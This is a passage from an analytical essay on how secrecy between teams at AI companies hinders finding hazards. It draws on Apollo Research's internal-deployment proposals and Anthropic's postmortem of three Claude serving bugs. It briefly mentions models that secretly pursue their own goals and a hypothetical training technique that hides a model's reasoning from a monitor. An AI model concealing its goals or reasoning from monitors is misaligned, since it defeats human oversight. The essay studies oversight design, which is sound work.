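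One participant in an online forum discussion had heard that companies already restrict the flow of information between teams. A safety team under such restrictions might have to ask people in each risky project to do the auditing themselves. Another participant, drawing on experience at Google, thought information flows poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the organisation works to improve it. These are second-hand reports and personal impressions, but if the second participant is right, lifting the formal restrictions would solve only part of the problem.

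### Apollo Research's proposals

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, consider who inside a company should know about powerful models that it uses internally, perhaps without ever releasing them. They work mostly at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and drew on rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Three of their proposals bear on what staff can see:

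- The company should grant access to these models in tiers, based on what people need for their work and possibly on security clearance.
- A board should oversee decisions about internal use, and a separate team should help it enforce the rules through monitoring and human review.
- Before internal use begins, the company should give selected people a system card that covers the model's abilities, test results and safety measures. These people would include cleared staff and government agencies.

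Stix and colleagues call their framework a first prototype. They designed it for models that secretly pursue their own goals and for companies that gain too much power. Most interaction hazards are more ordinary. The board would at least know that a secret model exists, but a component owner might not have clearance to read the card, and the board might not know what the owner knows. The board would need a way to ask owners what they depend on, and owners would need a way to raise concerns with the board. SB 53's reporting process wouldn't give most owners this, because it covers few of them.

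### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Limits on access made it harder for the company's engineers to find them.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 4 to 18 September |
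| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious errors | 2 September |
| Wrong choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 4 to 12 September |

At first the routing error affected only 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests to the model. Once a user's message had gone to a wrong server, their later messages tended to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

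The token fault's history went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most likely token when the model was set to avoid random choices. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch in how precisely different operations handled numbers, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast method of finding the most likely tokens, and that fault began to affect users once the workaround was gone.

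Both episodes involved a change interacting with a fault. The change on 29 August did serious harm only because of the routing error, and removing the workaround did harm only because of a fault the engineers didn't know about.

The three faults affected different models and platforms at different rates, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily tell them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the rise with that day's change.

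Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. The company says these limits kept engineers from examining conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the faults. It doesn't estimate how much time the engineers lost, and it considers its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem. Those evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

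Reading more conversations would have helped staff with some faults more than others. Anyone would notice a Thai word in an English answer, but an answer from the wrong server might just look weak. With the token fault, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so staff might not have been able to reproduce it even with the exact conversation.

Anthropic kept its privacy limits. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of the live system and better tools for investigating users' feedback while preserving their privacy.

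Nothing in the postmortem suggests that Anthropic's teams were hiding components from each other, so the case is a better test of access to private data than of tenting. It can still help to assess four designs between full access and strict secrecy.

### Reviewers who see across compartments

A company could clear a few people to look for conflicts between secret projects, but these reviewers would be valuable targets for spies. At level 4 of RAND's scheme, no single insider should be able to obtain all the secrets, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

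Dividing the work among reviewers would reduce the danger. Suppose a company sorts 12 compartments into four groups of three and appoints six reviewers, one for each pair of groups. For any two compartments, at least one reviewer can then see both, and nobody sees more than half. However, 108 of the 220 possible sets of three compartments span three groups, and no reviewer would see a hazard that depends on all three compartments in one of those sets. Reviewers would also know each compartment less well than its owner does.

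At Anthropic, such a reviewer could have compared the complaints on 29 August with that day's changes. But the engineers may already have had access to both, in which case they mainly needed someone assigned to compare them. A reviewer would have been much less likely to find the fault behind the workaround.

An AI tool could do some of this work, much as Anthropic's Code Review tool found the caching bug when it could read more repositories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access to code may reveal secrets to people who lack clearance. The tool could instead give an engineer only the name of someone to consult before making a change. The engineer would still learn that a hidden dependency exists, but not what it is.

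### Sharing interfaces and known hazards

Staff often need to know what a component does to the rest of the system without knowing how it works. The summariser's owner could disclose that the notes omit 40% of passing remarks and keep the method secret. The developers of a secret training technique could tell the monitor's owner that it makes models show less of their reasoning. This design probably takes the least work of the four, though a list of known hazards would also help an attacker.

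A note about known hazards would miss any that nobody has identified, and any that people can recognise only by studying the internals. If someone at Anthropic already knew that short requests did badly on the long-request servers, a note about this might have led the engineers who changed the traffic on 29 August to check where requests would go. But no note could have warned them that the workaround was hiding another fault, because they thought they had fixed the cause.

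### Temporary access with a record

At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" access for administrators. An administrator explains why they need access and receives permission for a specific task. The permission expires automatically, and the system records how the administrator uses it. A company could apply the same rule to engineers who need to read users' conversations or another team's code.

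Once Anthropic had opened its investigation in late August, a day's access to relevant conversations would probably have helped engineers find the corrupted output sooner. It would have helped much less in early August. If an engineer had read 100 random Sonnet 4 requests when the routing error affected 0.8% of them, the chance of seeing even one affected request would have been

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55%

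and the engineer might not have recognised it. That is a poor return for reading 100 people's messages. It makes more sense to ask users who complain for permission to read theirs, as Anthropic in effect does with its feedback buttons.

This design misses hazards that nobody suspects, because an engineer needs a reason to request access. It could also discourage the people best placed to find interactions between parts. In RAND's scheme, requesting material from many compartments triggers an alert for possible spying. A conscientious hazard reviewer would make similar requests, so the security team would need to know who the reviewers are.

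### Summaries without sensitive detail

Dr Chen receives a summary at level 2 and above. Whoever writes it has to judge what she needs and, like the invented summariser, could leave out a detail that seems incidental but matters to another component. Letting her ask follow-up questions would help, but she and the writer might both fail to realise that the missing detail is important.

Software can summarize users' conversations without anyone reading them. A count of unexpected characters would probably have revealed the corrupted output quickly, and Anthropic has since added tests for such characters to its deployment process.

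The routing error would have been harder to see. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of answers from the right servers are poor, compared with 30% from the wrong ones.

| | Poor answers overall | From the right servers | From the wrong servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers | 10.2% | 10% | 30% |
| 16% of requests go to the wrong servers | 13.2% | 10% | 30% |

In early August the overall figure would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. Separate figures for each type of server could have shown the problem from the start without exposing private messages, but only if someone had thought to separate short requests by server.
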